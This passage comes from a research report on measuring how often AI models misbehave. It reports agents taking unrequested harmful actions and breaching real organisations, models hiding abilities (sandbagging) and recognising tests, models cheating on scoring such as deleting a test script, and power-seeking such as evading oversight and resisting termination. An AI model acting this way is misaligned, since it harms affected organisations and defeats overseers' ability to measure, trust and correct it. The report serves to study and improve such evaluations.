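For seven of the ten models, an opportunity alone led to more misconduct than a threat alone. This weakens the objection that the scenarios are contrived, since an AI system working in an office would probably encounter opportunities for misconduct far more often than threats to shut it down. The scenarios also don't force models to misbehave, since the same ones that led Gemini 3.1 Pro to misbehave in most runs had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

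With both elements removed, every model's rate fell to between 0.0% and 1.3%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that agentic misalignment doesn't occur spontaneously, but these figures don't support a claim that strong. Each scenario's scoring guide covered a particular kind of misconduct, and removing the opportunity left the agent little chance to commit it. If this condition also had 875 runs per model, a result of zero would be compatible with a true rate of about 0.3%, which could still mean many incidents in a widely used product.

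A human expert who rated 105 of the responses mostly agreed with the judge's scores. Where they disagreed about misconduct, the judge had often treated neutral wording as malicious, so some of the low rates may be overestimates.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for four signs that a model understood what it was doing: its reasoning mentioned the threat, mentioned the opportunity, recognised that taking the opportunity would be wrong, and gave a reason for its choice. Gemini 3 Flash misbehaved in 54.6% of runs but showed all four signs in only about 30%, so in at least 24% of runs it misbehaved without showing all four. These runs still count towards propensity, though they may need a different remedy from deliberate misconduct.

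In 2026, AISI tested for unrequested harm in a more technical setting. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026), a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack, which involves tampering with software or services the victim relies on, in 29.2% of runs. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs. The attacks were simulated, and their targets were outside the scope of the task.

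These figures are shares of simulated runs in which the model already had a task with set limits, so Astra's 29% is not the share of all its conversations in which it attacks someone. AISI ran the tests with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. That doesn't encourage the model to attack, so the comparison still concerns what the models do unasked, but it describes the model without the filters that the released product has.

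AISI's testing also reportedly recorded 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. That is 8.2% of runs (95% interval roughly 4% to 15%), or about 0.16 actions per run. The share of runs measures how often any unsanctioned action occurred, while the average per run also depends on how many occurred in each affected run.

Real incidents are partial evidence against the objection that only scripted dilemmas produce this behaviour. In July 2026, agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, which investigated, judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked. In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Nobody had designed either situation as a test of propensity. But incidents alone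 aren't enough to calculate a rate, which also requires the number of comparable runs in which nothing happened.

### Models that recognise the test

All of these rates depend on the model behaving in a test as it would elsewhere. It may not do so if it recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Gupta and colleagues measured this in their four Bloom benchmarks by having the judge look for runs in which the model indicated, unprompted, that the interaction was a test. Evaluation awareness recurred in only 4 of the 16 models: Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and xAI's Grok 4. Within the Claude family, the newer models had high rates, which is evidence of a rise from one generation to the next. Gupta and colleagues warn that evaluation awareness could increase if Bloom's scenarios end up in training data.

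The measurement misses any model that recognises a test without mentioning it, so the true extent could be greater.

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the measured rate of misbehaviour will be too low. Suppose a model recognises 60% of test scenarios and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 5% of the rest. Testers will record a rate of 2%, although the model would misbehave in 5% of comparable real situations, where there is no test to recognise. If its successor recognises 90% of test scenarios but is otherwise the same, the recorded rate will fall to 0.5%, and the developer may report a fourfold improvement even though both models behave the same in real use.

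The bias could also go in the opposite direction. A model that takes a scenario for a game or fiction might do things it would not do to real people.

Bloom's results give some evidence of the first effect. In tests of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured itself, runs with more signs of evaluation awareness showed less bias. The measured rate of bias rose slightly when the researchers dropped runs that showed strong signs of awareness or had an unrealistic or invalid scenario. This correction is only partial, because it keeps runs where the model recognised the test without saying so. It also changes the mix of scenarios, since crude ones are probably easier to recognise.

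*AM-BENCH* leaves the agent to discover the threat and the opportunity itself, to try to keep it from recognising the test. Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning showed all four signs of understanding in 99.8% of runs, so it almost always noticed what the testers had planted. This makes its near-zero rate hard to interpret. The model may have behaved well because it understood the situation, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, or because it also suspected a test. The four questions about its reasoning don't cover whether it suspected one.

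Testers can instead tell the model that it is being watched more or less closely, to see whether its behaviour changes. *PropensityBench* does this with a set of messages labelled "evaluation awareness", which tell the agent that reviews are becoming rarer and the risk of being caught is falling, eventually to about 0.01%. Models used forbidden tools more often after receiving these messages. But few employers would send an agent such a message, so a model that is good at recognising tests might recognise this one.

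## Estimating how often a rare behaviour will occur in deployment

A model can pass safety tests even if it behaves exactly as it does in deployment, because the dangerous behaviour may be too rare to appear. Model B in the invented example attacks someone about once in ten million ordinary sessions, so a test of a million sessions has about a 10% chance of containing an attack.

### What a clean result rules out

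If a behaviour occurs in a fraction p of independent trials, the chance of a clean result, meaning no occurrences in n trials, is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 clean trials, testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.3%, since a higher rate would have given a clean result less than 5% of the time. The rule is also behind the 0.3% success rate that 1,000 failed jailbreak attempts left possible for the models at the top of the *AI Security Leaderboard*.

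By the same arithmetic, a behaviour with a rate of one in a million has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a million uses, and a 95% chance in three million. To show with 95% confidence that B's rate is no higher than one in ten million, testers would need 30 million sessions without an attack. After only a million such sessions, the rate could still be as high as three in a million, or about 30 attacks a day if the model serves ten million sessions daily.

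The rule of three limits how high the rate could be, but it doesn't show how far a clean result should change anyone's opinion of the model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result would be under two hypotheses. If the harm rate is p₁ under the worrying hypothesis and p₀ under the acceptable one, the ratio for a clean result is

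Λ = (1 − p₁)ⁿ / (1 − p₀)ⁿ.

Multiplying the prior odds of the worrying hypothesis by Λ gives the new odds. A Λ of 1 is no evidence either way, and a Λ near 0 is strong evidence of safety.

AdvBench is a public set of 520 harmful prompts. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% is 0.77 times as likely to complete the set without a harmful response as a model with half that rate, since (0.999/0.9995)⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should still put the chance of the higher one at about 44% after seeing no harmful responses.

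For more common harms, a test of the same size is informative. The table gives the number of clean prompts Kaur calculates for each of three standards. The first keeps the chance of false certification, where a model with the stated rate gets a clean result, below 5%. The other two reduce the odds that the model has the stated rate rather than half of it.

| Harm rate in question | False certification below 5% | Odds halved | Odds cut tenfold |
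|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 138 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 13,862 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 138,629 | 460,514 |

The 299 prompts in the first row cut the odds by a factor of about 4.5 rather than ten, because a model with a rate of 0.5% would also usually fail to give a clean result. Comparing two models is even harder. If one has a harm rate of 1% and the other 0.5%, a test with AdvBench's 520 prompts would detect the difference only about 23% of the time.

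Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest factor by which a single result can shift the odds within a fixed testing budget. With at most 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds for harm rates below about one in 72,000. Relabelling or combining the same results doesn't raise the ceiling. A stricter scoring rule that also counts borderline answers might raise it, because the counted event becomes more common. Eight widely used test suites that Kaur examined have between 250 and 2,100 prompts, which is enough to test for harms that occur around 1% of the time but far too few for harms that occur 0.01% of the time.

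The paper is a preprint by a single author at the research lab of APIsec, a security company, but its derivation can be checked by hand, and the formulas and figures above are correct. One of its main comparisons is easy to misread. It reports that at a harm rate of 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a result with one harmful answer. Both results favour the safer hypothesis, because a model with a 1% rate would be expected to give about five harmful answers and a model with half that rate between two and three. Kaur acknowledges the change in the direction of the evidence, but the introduction describes a clean result as outweighing a failure, which suggests that the two support opposite hypotheses.

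### Whether the test can tell a safe model from an unsafe one

The same formula applies to red-teaming, with a campaign's chance of success in place of the harm rate. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new model, the ratio is 0.1/0.9, so the failure cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. With harm rates of 0.1% for unsafe models and 0.05% for acceptable ones, an ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response to cut the odds by as much.

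If the campaign succeeds against 90% of both kinds of model, its failure is no evidence of safety, because both kinds are equally likely to defeat it. If it succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, even five separate failures are slightly weaker evidence than the single failure above. All three campaigns would have the same 90% attack success rate against unsafe models. That rate alone doesn't show how strong the evidence from a failure is, which depends on the gap between the success rates against unsafe and acceptable models. The percentages are Kaur's hypothetical examples.

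Testers need a positive control, a model known to show the behaviour, to measure how often a procedure detects unsafe models. Without one, a clean result might mean only that the procedure doesn't work. Gupta and colleagues used something close to a positive control when they tested Bloom on models they had instructed to show odd habits. Suppose a control shows that a judge notices the behaviour only 20% of the time it occurs. A thousand clean trials would then rule out only rates above about 1.5%, five times the upper limit that the rule of three gives on its own.

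A positive control can mislead testers if the model under test recognises evaluations and the control doesn't, because the procedure will then look more sensitive than it is. Testers also can't easily estimate how often a procedure succeeds against acceptable models, since they would first have to know that a model is acceptable.

Kaur also warns against counting every prompt in a red-team campaign as a separate trial. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. To get a second trial, testers have to start again with a different person or a fresh random seed and no shared notes.

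### Forecasting from near misses

A clean result treats all prompts alike, although some may have come much closer to producing harm than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these near misses to predict what will happen at a larger scale. (Erik Jones, who led this work at Anthropic, is not the Jones of the AutoElicit study.)

They begin by measuring each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the behaviour. A query that gets a refusal on every ordinary try may still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000. They convert each probability p into a score,

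ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as p rises and spreads out the very small probabilities. Then they take the ten highest scores in the evaluation and fit a straight line,

log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where S(ψ) is the fraction of queries that score above ψ. To forecast a deployment with n queries, they extend the line to the score that only one query in n should exceed, which is −(log n + b)/a, and convert that score back into a probability.

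Suppose, as a made-up example, that in an evaluation of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The magnitude of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, when the number of queries increases tenfold. If the line continues, each further tenfold increase reduces the magnitude by a third again. The most dangerous query in 10,000 would then produce the behaviour about 0.2% of the time, and the most dangerous in 100,000 about 1.7% of the time. A tester who sampled one answer to each of the original 1,000 queries would almost certainly not have seen the behaviour.

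The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three distributions. The tail of one of them, the Gumbel distribution, is a straight line on this scale. Jones and colleagues give a heuristic argument for expecting the Gumbel distribution in language models, but rely mainly on how well it fits the data.

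The researchers tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The tested models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions, all from 2024. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000 queries, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

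Across all the combinations of evaluation and deployment size tested, 72% of forecasts missed by no more than a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method is therefore often useful but sometimes badly wrong. It underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

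Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute for researchers with access to the model's internal probabilities. But a model can give real users the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a keyword that signalled useful instructions. When no evaluation query had produced the keyword more than half the time but at least one deployment query did, the forecasts predicted this in 75% of cases. Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, and measuring a probability of one in 10,000 this way would require many thousands of samples per query.

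Small probabilities add up over many queries, so Jones and colleagues also forecast the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each query once. Their forecasts from 1,000 queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

What we can learn about propensity from a forecast depends on where the queries come from. The queries about dangerous substances imitated people trying to misuse the model, so those forecasts estimate how likely such people are to succeed by chance. Jones and colleagues also forecast how often different system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model, would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose power-seeking or similar answers. This test was closer to ordinary use, but its answers were multiple-choice, which may be a poor guide to what an agent would do.

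### Later tests of the forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on toxic messages that real people had sent to ChatGPT, taken from the public WildChat collection. They measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to show a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050, only about eight times as many, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

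The forecast relies on two assumptions. The first is that the tail stays straight out to the scale of deployment. If it curves upward, the forecast will be too low. The second is that the evaluation includes the kinds of query that cause the worst failures. Suppose that one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. An evaluation of a million prompts would probably contain none of these, while a deployment of ten billion would contain about a hundred. The forecast would then miss these failures, even if the line fitted the scores from the million prompts well.

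The second assumption may explain some of the difference between the two sets of results. Jones and colleagues generated all their queries for a given substance in the same way, so a random subset was likely to resemble the rest. Messages from real users are more varied. But the models in the later test had at most 32 billion parameters, and starting with an offensive word is a much milder behaviour than giving weapons advice, so the size of the errors may not carry over to leading models.

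Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models to make the forecast more accurate. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training reduced the forecast's squared error about 60-fold and also lowered the worst-case risk. The training helps only with behaviours that developers have thought to train on, and they still need to check the new forecast on inputs not used in the training.

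Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, also use extreme value theory to forecast risk on unseen queries. They tested this on 25 paraphrases of each of 309 queries, randomly split into 30% for evaluation and 70% for deployment. The deployment set was little more than twice the size of the evaluation set, and paraphrases of the same query would usually have been in both. This was a much easier test than forecasting a deployment with a thousand times as many queries from strangers.

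Researchers can also estimate the probability of a rare event in stages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, first find the level of severity that a fixed share of random prompts exceeds. They then generate more prompts that exceed that level, find the higher level that the same share of those exceeds, and repeat until they reach the behaviour they care about. Multiplying the shares gives the behaviour's estimated probability. If each of three stages keeps 10% of the prompts, and 30% of those left show the behaviour, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.03%.

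Eshra and colleagues used the method to study extremely long or repetitive answers, in some cases with as few as 200 evaluations. The probability applies to prompts that a program builds by turning random numbers into strings of tokens, and few users would type anything similar. The researchers say their figures are for comparing models under controlled conditions, not for estimating how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

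### A lower bound from a search

A clean result gives an upper bound on a behaviour's rate, while a successful search for the behaviour can give a lower bound. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, trains models called investigator agents to write prompts that draw out a chosen behaviour. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury et al., 2025) describes an early version. This training works poorly when the behaviour is very rare, because almost every prompt the agent tries fails and the agent gets no signal about which failures came closest.

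Transluce addresses this problem with the propensity bound (PRBO). Its summary, reproduced on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, describes a lower bound on how often, and how much, a model's responses meet a criterion written in ordinary language. Schwettmann (2025) explained in the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* that the technique samples from a separate proposal model, which gives the investigator a smoother reward.

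A standard argument from probability theory shows how a second model can provide such a bound. In its simplest form, the proposal model q writes only responses y that show the behaviour, and the tester checks how likely the target model would have been to write them in answer to the prompt x. Then

log P(behaviour | x) ≥ average of [log p(y | x) − log q(y)],

where p(y | x) is the target's probability of writing y and the average is over responses drawn from q.

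Suppose a target model can give two harmful answers to a prompt, one with probability 0.01% and the other with probability 0.03%, so the true rate is 0.04%. A proposal model that writes each answer half the time gives a lower bound of about 0.035%. If it writes only the first, the bound is 0.01%. The bound can be too low when the proposal model misses some harmful answers, but only sampling error or mistakes in judging the responses can make it too high. The tester also doesn't have to wait for the target to produce the behaviour itself.

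The propensity bound applies to prompts that an investigator agent has searched for, so in this report's terms it is closer to a bound on elicitation probability than to one on propensity. In one of Schwettmann's examples, the investigator posed as an anxious and depressed user, and the model Qwen encouraged self-harm. Schwettmann notes that such a search doesn't show how likely the situation is in real use, and suggests measuring behaviour on real user data or in realistic simulations of users.

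To put a lower bound on the deployment rate, an investigator who has found prompts that trigger the behaviour needs to know how common similar prompts are and how often the model shows the behaviour in response. If similar prompts make up one in a million conversations, and the model shows the behaviour in at least 0.5% of its answers to them, the overall rate is at least one in 200 million. The true rate could be far higher, because prompts the investigator never found could also trigger the behaviour.

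### Replaying real conversations

A developer that has already released a model has a record of what people ask it. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers began to publish work on evaluations built from such records. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a fuller version from 2026. The researchers take a random sample of conversations with the earlier model, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply, and another model checks it for misbehaviour. The researchers use the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model will misbehave, then compare the forecast with the actual rate after release.

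Of the methods here, this one comes closest to measuring propensity directly, because nobody selects the conversations to provoke the behaviour. It also gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested. A detector classified about 5% of both the real and the replayed conversations as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of the traditional tests.

The researchers compared forecasts with outcomes for three releases in the GPT-5 series and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about tool use. Forecasts and outcomes had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. In the 13 cases where the rate of disallowed content changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between models, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 12 times. OpenAI's usual tests, which reuse prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour, predicted it correctly 7 times.

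The simulation did less well against the simple assumption that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The researchers had registered in advance the prediction that the simulation would beat this assumption for GPT-5.4. It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better, so the results did not support the prediction. When rates changed substantially, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the simulation had the smaller error in 8 of 11 categories. It also beat OpenAI's usual tests in 6 of the 9 categories where the researchers could compare them, but they don't treat that result as confirmatory because they had corrected errors in the analysis after seeing the outcomes.

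The largest error was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming no change from the previous model would have given a much closer estimate of 11 per 100,000.

Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, such as in how tools worked. Changes in what users asked mattered less. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product's environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. In later work on coding agents, they gave a second model access to the original code and records of past tool calls, and had it imitate the results of new calls. Another model did no better than chance at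 telling the simulated sessions from real ones.

Evaluations still cannot reliably detect rare behaviours. The least common kind of misbehaviour in the GPT-5.4 study appeared about twice per 100,000 replies. Even on favourable assumptions about the auditing software, the check for new kinds of misbehaviour could have missed any that occurred less than once in about 35,000 replies. Williams and colleagues say that a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations is unlikely to show up in a simulation of a million, as with model B.

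One suggestion is to test a larger share of the conversations in which harm is likely, then correct for the oversampling. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 asks an agent to work on a live computer network. Testers could replay 10,000 of these conversations and find the behaviour in 50, or 0.5%. Such conversations would then contribute one case per two million conversations overall. A random sample of a million conversations would probably have missed it. This method works only if the developer knows which conversations are risky and how common they are.

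### When the trials do not represent deployment

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, but test sets often contain many versions of the same prompt. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so each extra version adds less information than a new prompt would. Kaur estimates the loss by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, a set of 520 prompts gives about as much information as 153 independent ones. If the behaviour never occurs in testing, the upper bound on its rate is then roughly 2% rather than 0.57%.

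Sampling the same prompt several times creates a similar problem. In Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal for four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and for one of the four prompts about half were bad. As Kaur points out, the card reports how many prompts produced a bad response but not how many of the 1,640 responses were bad, although the second number better reflects how often users would receive one.

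Failures in deployment can also come in groups. A business might copy one faulty instruction into a thousand agents, which then all fail together. If a behaviour with an average rate of one in a million always occurs in groups of a thousand, the chance of seeing any in a million uses is about 0.1%, compared with 63% if the failures were independent.

A more basic problem is that test inputs may differ from real ones. Passing any number of tests doesn't limit how often the behaviour could occur on kinds of input the tests leave out. The system that gave bomb-making instructions in response to Morse code could have passed a test of any size that contained only ordinary text. When Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries, the prompts within the sets were about three times as similar to each other as to the queries. Most of the users were not attackers, so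 this doesn't show that the sets are bad imitations of real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

Production traffic solves part of this problem. OpenAI's main study excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files and API traffic, so its forecasts apply best to ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Outsiders can't see any of OpenAI's production traffic. When Williams and colleagues replayed public WildChat conversations, the forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent production data.

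Past traffic also can't show how people will use abilities that the old model lacked. Someone who gave up on the old model after two refusals may keep trying with a more capable one, and a business may give the new model tasks that it didn't trust the old one to do. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who don't adjust their queries to the model's answers, and acknowledge that real attackers may. If 1,000 people each make one attempt at misuse, with a one in 100,000 chance of success, the expected number of successes is 0.01. But if one of them finds a jailbreak that works half the time and posts it online, the next 1,000 attempts using it would produce about 500 successes.

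## How one quantity distorts the measurement of another

Model A in the invented example completed the attack in only 5% of attempts, and its testers took this as a measure of its capability. But A would get the same score if it were as capable as B and deliberately failed most of the time. The testers would then have measured a propensity and reported it as a capability. Capability and elicitation effort can similarly distort measurements of propensity.

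### Models that hide an ability

A sandbagging model has an ability but underperforms while appearing to try. This differs from ordinary failure, where the model lacks the ability, and from refusal, where it openly doesn't try. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) also distinguishes sandbagging that developers train into a model in order to study it from sandbagging that emerges from what the model has learned. Experiments on recovering hidden abilities mostly use models trained to underperform, because the researchers then know what there is to recover.

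Researchers usually test elicitation methods by training a model to do badly unless the prompt contains a password, then trying to restore its performance without the password. One group compared methods this way on multiple-choice questions related to weapons of mass destruction and on programming problems. On the multiple-choice questions, several methods recovered the hidden knowledge, including putting solved examples in the prompt and writing the first words of the model's answer for it. Combining methods helped. Activation steering, which alters the model's internal signals as it runs, did not work.

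The group also used circuit-breaking, training that disrupts a model's internal representation of a task, to build models whose abilities were harder to elicit. Prompting could still recover the multiple-choice answers from these models. On the programming problems, only fine-tuning worked, either by training the model on the task itself or by training it not to refuse. A tester who relied on prompts would therefore have underestimated these models on programming, where dangerous abilities are harder to test with multiple-choice questions.

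Those researchers knew which models had hidden abilities, but testers of a real model would not. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team train five models and a second team work out which were sandbagging. Cedar sandbagged by imitating a much smaller model on many tasks, and Oak did so only on hacking exercises. The other three were harmless, but two had odd habits meant to mislead the testers, such as using too many double negatives, and the third, Yew, was a small model padded with inert layers to look like a large one.

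After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining internal activity, the testers had classified one of the five models correctly. They wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". They estimated a more than 90% chance that each harmless model was sandbagging, although the rules rewarded confident answers, which probably inflated these figures. They suspected Yew partly because it was less capable than they had expected.

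The testers then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They fine-tuned on a single correct demonstration of a task and looked for a jump in the score. Cedar's scores rose strongly and the testers identified the model, but they still classified only two of the five models correctly. They ran out of time to try the method on Oak's hacking exercises. Later analysis found that it would have raised Oak's score there by about 35 percentage points.

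The amount that training raises a model's score is a poor measure of how much the model was hiding. Training raised Oak's hacking score by 35 points, but its password raised the score by only 13, so most of the 35 points must have come from something else, such as new learning. The same training raised a harmless model's score on difficult science questions by 10 points. At noughts and crosses, the training brought most models close to 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration.

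Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend training on the task before scoring it, whether or not anyone suspects sandbagging. Testers then don't have to identify the sandbaggers, but they need permission to train the model and a correct solution to show it. The training also has to match the test, because training on other tasks helped with Cedar, which underperformed broadly, but didn't work against selective sandbagging like Oak's. Anti-refusal training recovered none of either model's lost performance, probably because both gave plausible wrong answers instead of refusing.

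The result is encouraging, but both sandbagging models came from the same base model. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag because of goals they have acquired. Testers may also be able to recover hidden ability by disabling attention heads, the parts of a language model that pass information between positions in a text. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability*, researchers disabled the heads whose connections changed most during sandbagging. This recovered more of the hidden ability and barely reduced performance under honest conditions.

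Testers also want to detect sandbagging from the answers alone. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a test psychologists use to identify people faking an impairment. With four options per question, someone who knows nothing will get about 25 out of 100 right by guessing. Someone who gets only 10 right almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them, since guessing would produce a score that low less than once in a thousand tries. But small language models told to underperform tended to favour options in certain positions instead of avoiding the correct answer, so the test didn't detect them. It would also fail to detect a model that imitates a weaker model whose scores are above chance.

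### Which tests a model could game

*Thinking About Propensity Evaluations* quotes the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who defines an alignment evaluation as a test of when a model would try to do some task. A model could game such a test more easily than a capability test, because testers can use training to stop a model from deliberately failing a capability test, but training can't show them what the model would have done without it.

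If testers only prompt a model and it recognises the test, it can give whatever answer suits it. Making the test more realistic may not be enough, because a cautious model could behave well until it saw something that testers can't fake. The standard example is the factorisation of a number too large for anyone to factor today.

Reinforcement learning makes it harder for a model to fail a capability test on purpose, because failing loses reward. The model can still resist by exploration hacking, in which it never produces a success and so leaves training nothing to reinforce. Training on correct demonstrations prevents this, because the model no longer has to find the solution itself. To resist demonstrations, it would need to influence how training changes its own weights, which researchers call gradient hacking. That would probably take a detailed understanding of its own training, so capability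 tests with good demonstrations may remain reliable for a long time.

None of this makes propensity tests reliable. Once testers have trained a model to carry out an attack, they can no longer use it to measure how often the original model would have attacked.

One reply is that the argument applies only to a model that can recognise tests and has some reason to game them. Today's tests may be good enough for models that lack either, but testers need evidence from outside the tests that a model does lack one of them. Another reply is to build tests from real use, as OpenAI's researchers did by replaying real conversations. A model that waited for unforgeable proof before misbehaving would also behave well in nearly all of its real use, so a low estimate of its overall propensity would be correct. It could still do great harm in the few cases where the proof appeared.

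Testers can also look inside the model. In the auditing game, they used probes, simple classifiers trained to recognise deception from a model's internal activity. The probes gave Cedar high scores on many tasks, although its transcripts showed nothing suspicious. But double negatives also triggered the probes in a harmless model, and the testers didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them. It is similarly difficult to replace behavioural tests with an understanding of the model's internals, because there is not yet a reliable way to check how good that understanding is.

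### Scores earned by cheating

Cheating can make a capability score too high. METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this so often that METR's estimates of its time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating runs.

Each way of scoring runs in which a model cheats relies on a different assumption about how it would have done honestly. Suppose a model attempts a task ten times, with three honest successes, two honest failures and five cheats. Counting the cheats as failures gives a success rate of 30% and assumes the model could not have succeeded honestly in any of those five runs. Counting them as successes gives 80% and assumes it would have succeeded honestly in all of them. Discarding them gives 60% and assumes it would have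 succeeded at the same rate as in the other five runs.

Discarding runs where the model cheated fits Harding and Sharadin's definition of capability, because a cheating model isn't attempting the intended task. But models probably cheat most on tasks they can't do honestly, so the remaining runs may be on unusually easy tasks. Discarding runs also left METR with no data for GPT-5.6 Sol on several of the long tasks that were most informative, which made the resulting estimate of 71 hours highly uncertain.

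How cheating is scored also affects comparisons between models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the 11.3-hour figure puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Those positions depend on counting every cheat as a failure.

Pressure to succeed can raise both honest effort and cheating. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) had seven models administer a Linux computer. GPT-5.2 completed 57% of its tasks under normal instructions and 75% when the prompt threatened to terminate it for poor results and warned that someone would review its work for shortcuts. It also gamed the tests most often with this prompt, so the researchers couldn't tell whether it had tried harder or cheated more. In one run, after struggling to set up a server, it deleted the test script.

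The best correction is to close the loophole and run the same tasks again. Until testers do that, they can report the range from 30% to 80% and give the cheating rate separately. METR believes the prompts and exact task wording also influence how often models cheat, so these belong in the report too. For misuse, the kind of cheat matters, because an attacker can use an unintended route into a network but not a trick that only fools the scorer.

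### Weakness that looks like good behaviour

Suppose that one model attempts an attack in 5% of ordinary sessions and succeeds in 2% of its attempts, while another attempts an attack in 0.125% of sessions and succeeds in 80% of its attempts. Both complete an attack in 0.1% of sessions. If the first model's success rate rises to 80% and nothing else changes, it will complete attacks in 4% of sessions. It will still attempt them in 5% of sessions, but its developer may see the rise in completed attacks and think that it has become more aggressive.

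Testers can avoid this mistake by counting attempts as well as completed harm, or by supplying tools that do the dangerous work, as *PropensityBench* does. But even attempts depend on ability, because a model has to notice an opportunity before it can take it. In *SysAdmin*, Grok 4 Fast had the best record of the seven models, with no power-seeking in 400 tasks. It usually gave up on difficult tasks after four or five turns, and it completed no more than 43% of tasks in any condition. It also never opened the test files, so it never learned how to game the tests. A more persistent model with the same tendencies might have had a worse record.

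Azarm and colleagues define power-seeking as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task requires. A judge model flagged it in 51 of 2,800 tasks (1.8%), and human reviewers upheld 40 of those flags. The rate was 8.7% in tasks that took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% in those that took five or fewer. The researchers used the number of turns as a stand-in for difficulty and concluded that models misbehaved more on harder tasks.

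Their data give this some support. The association remained when they controlled for task, so it isn't due only to a few tasks being both long and tempting. In that analysis, each extra turn multiplied the odds of a flag by about 1.2. The overall rank correlation was only 0.098, but flags were so rare that even a perfect ordering could not have produced a correlation much above 0.23.

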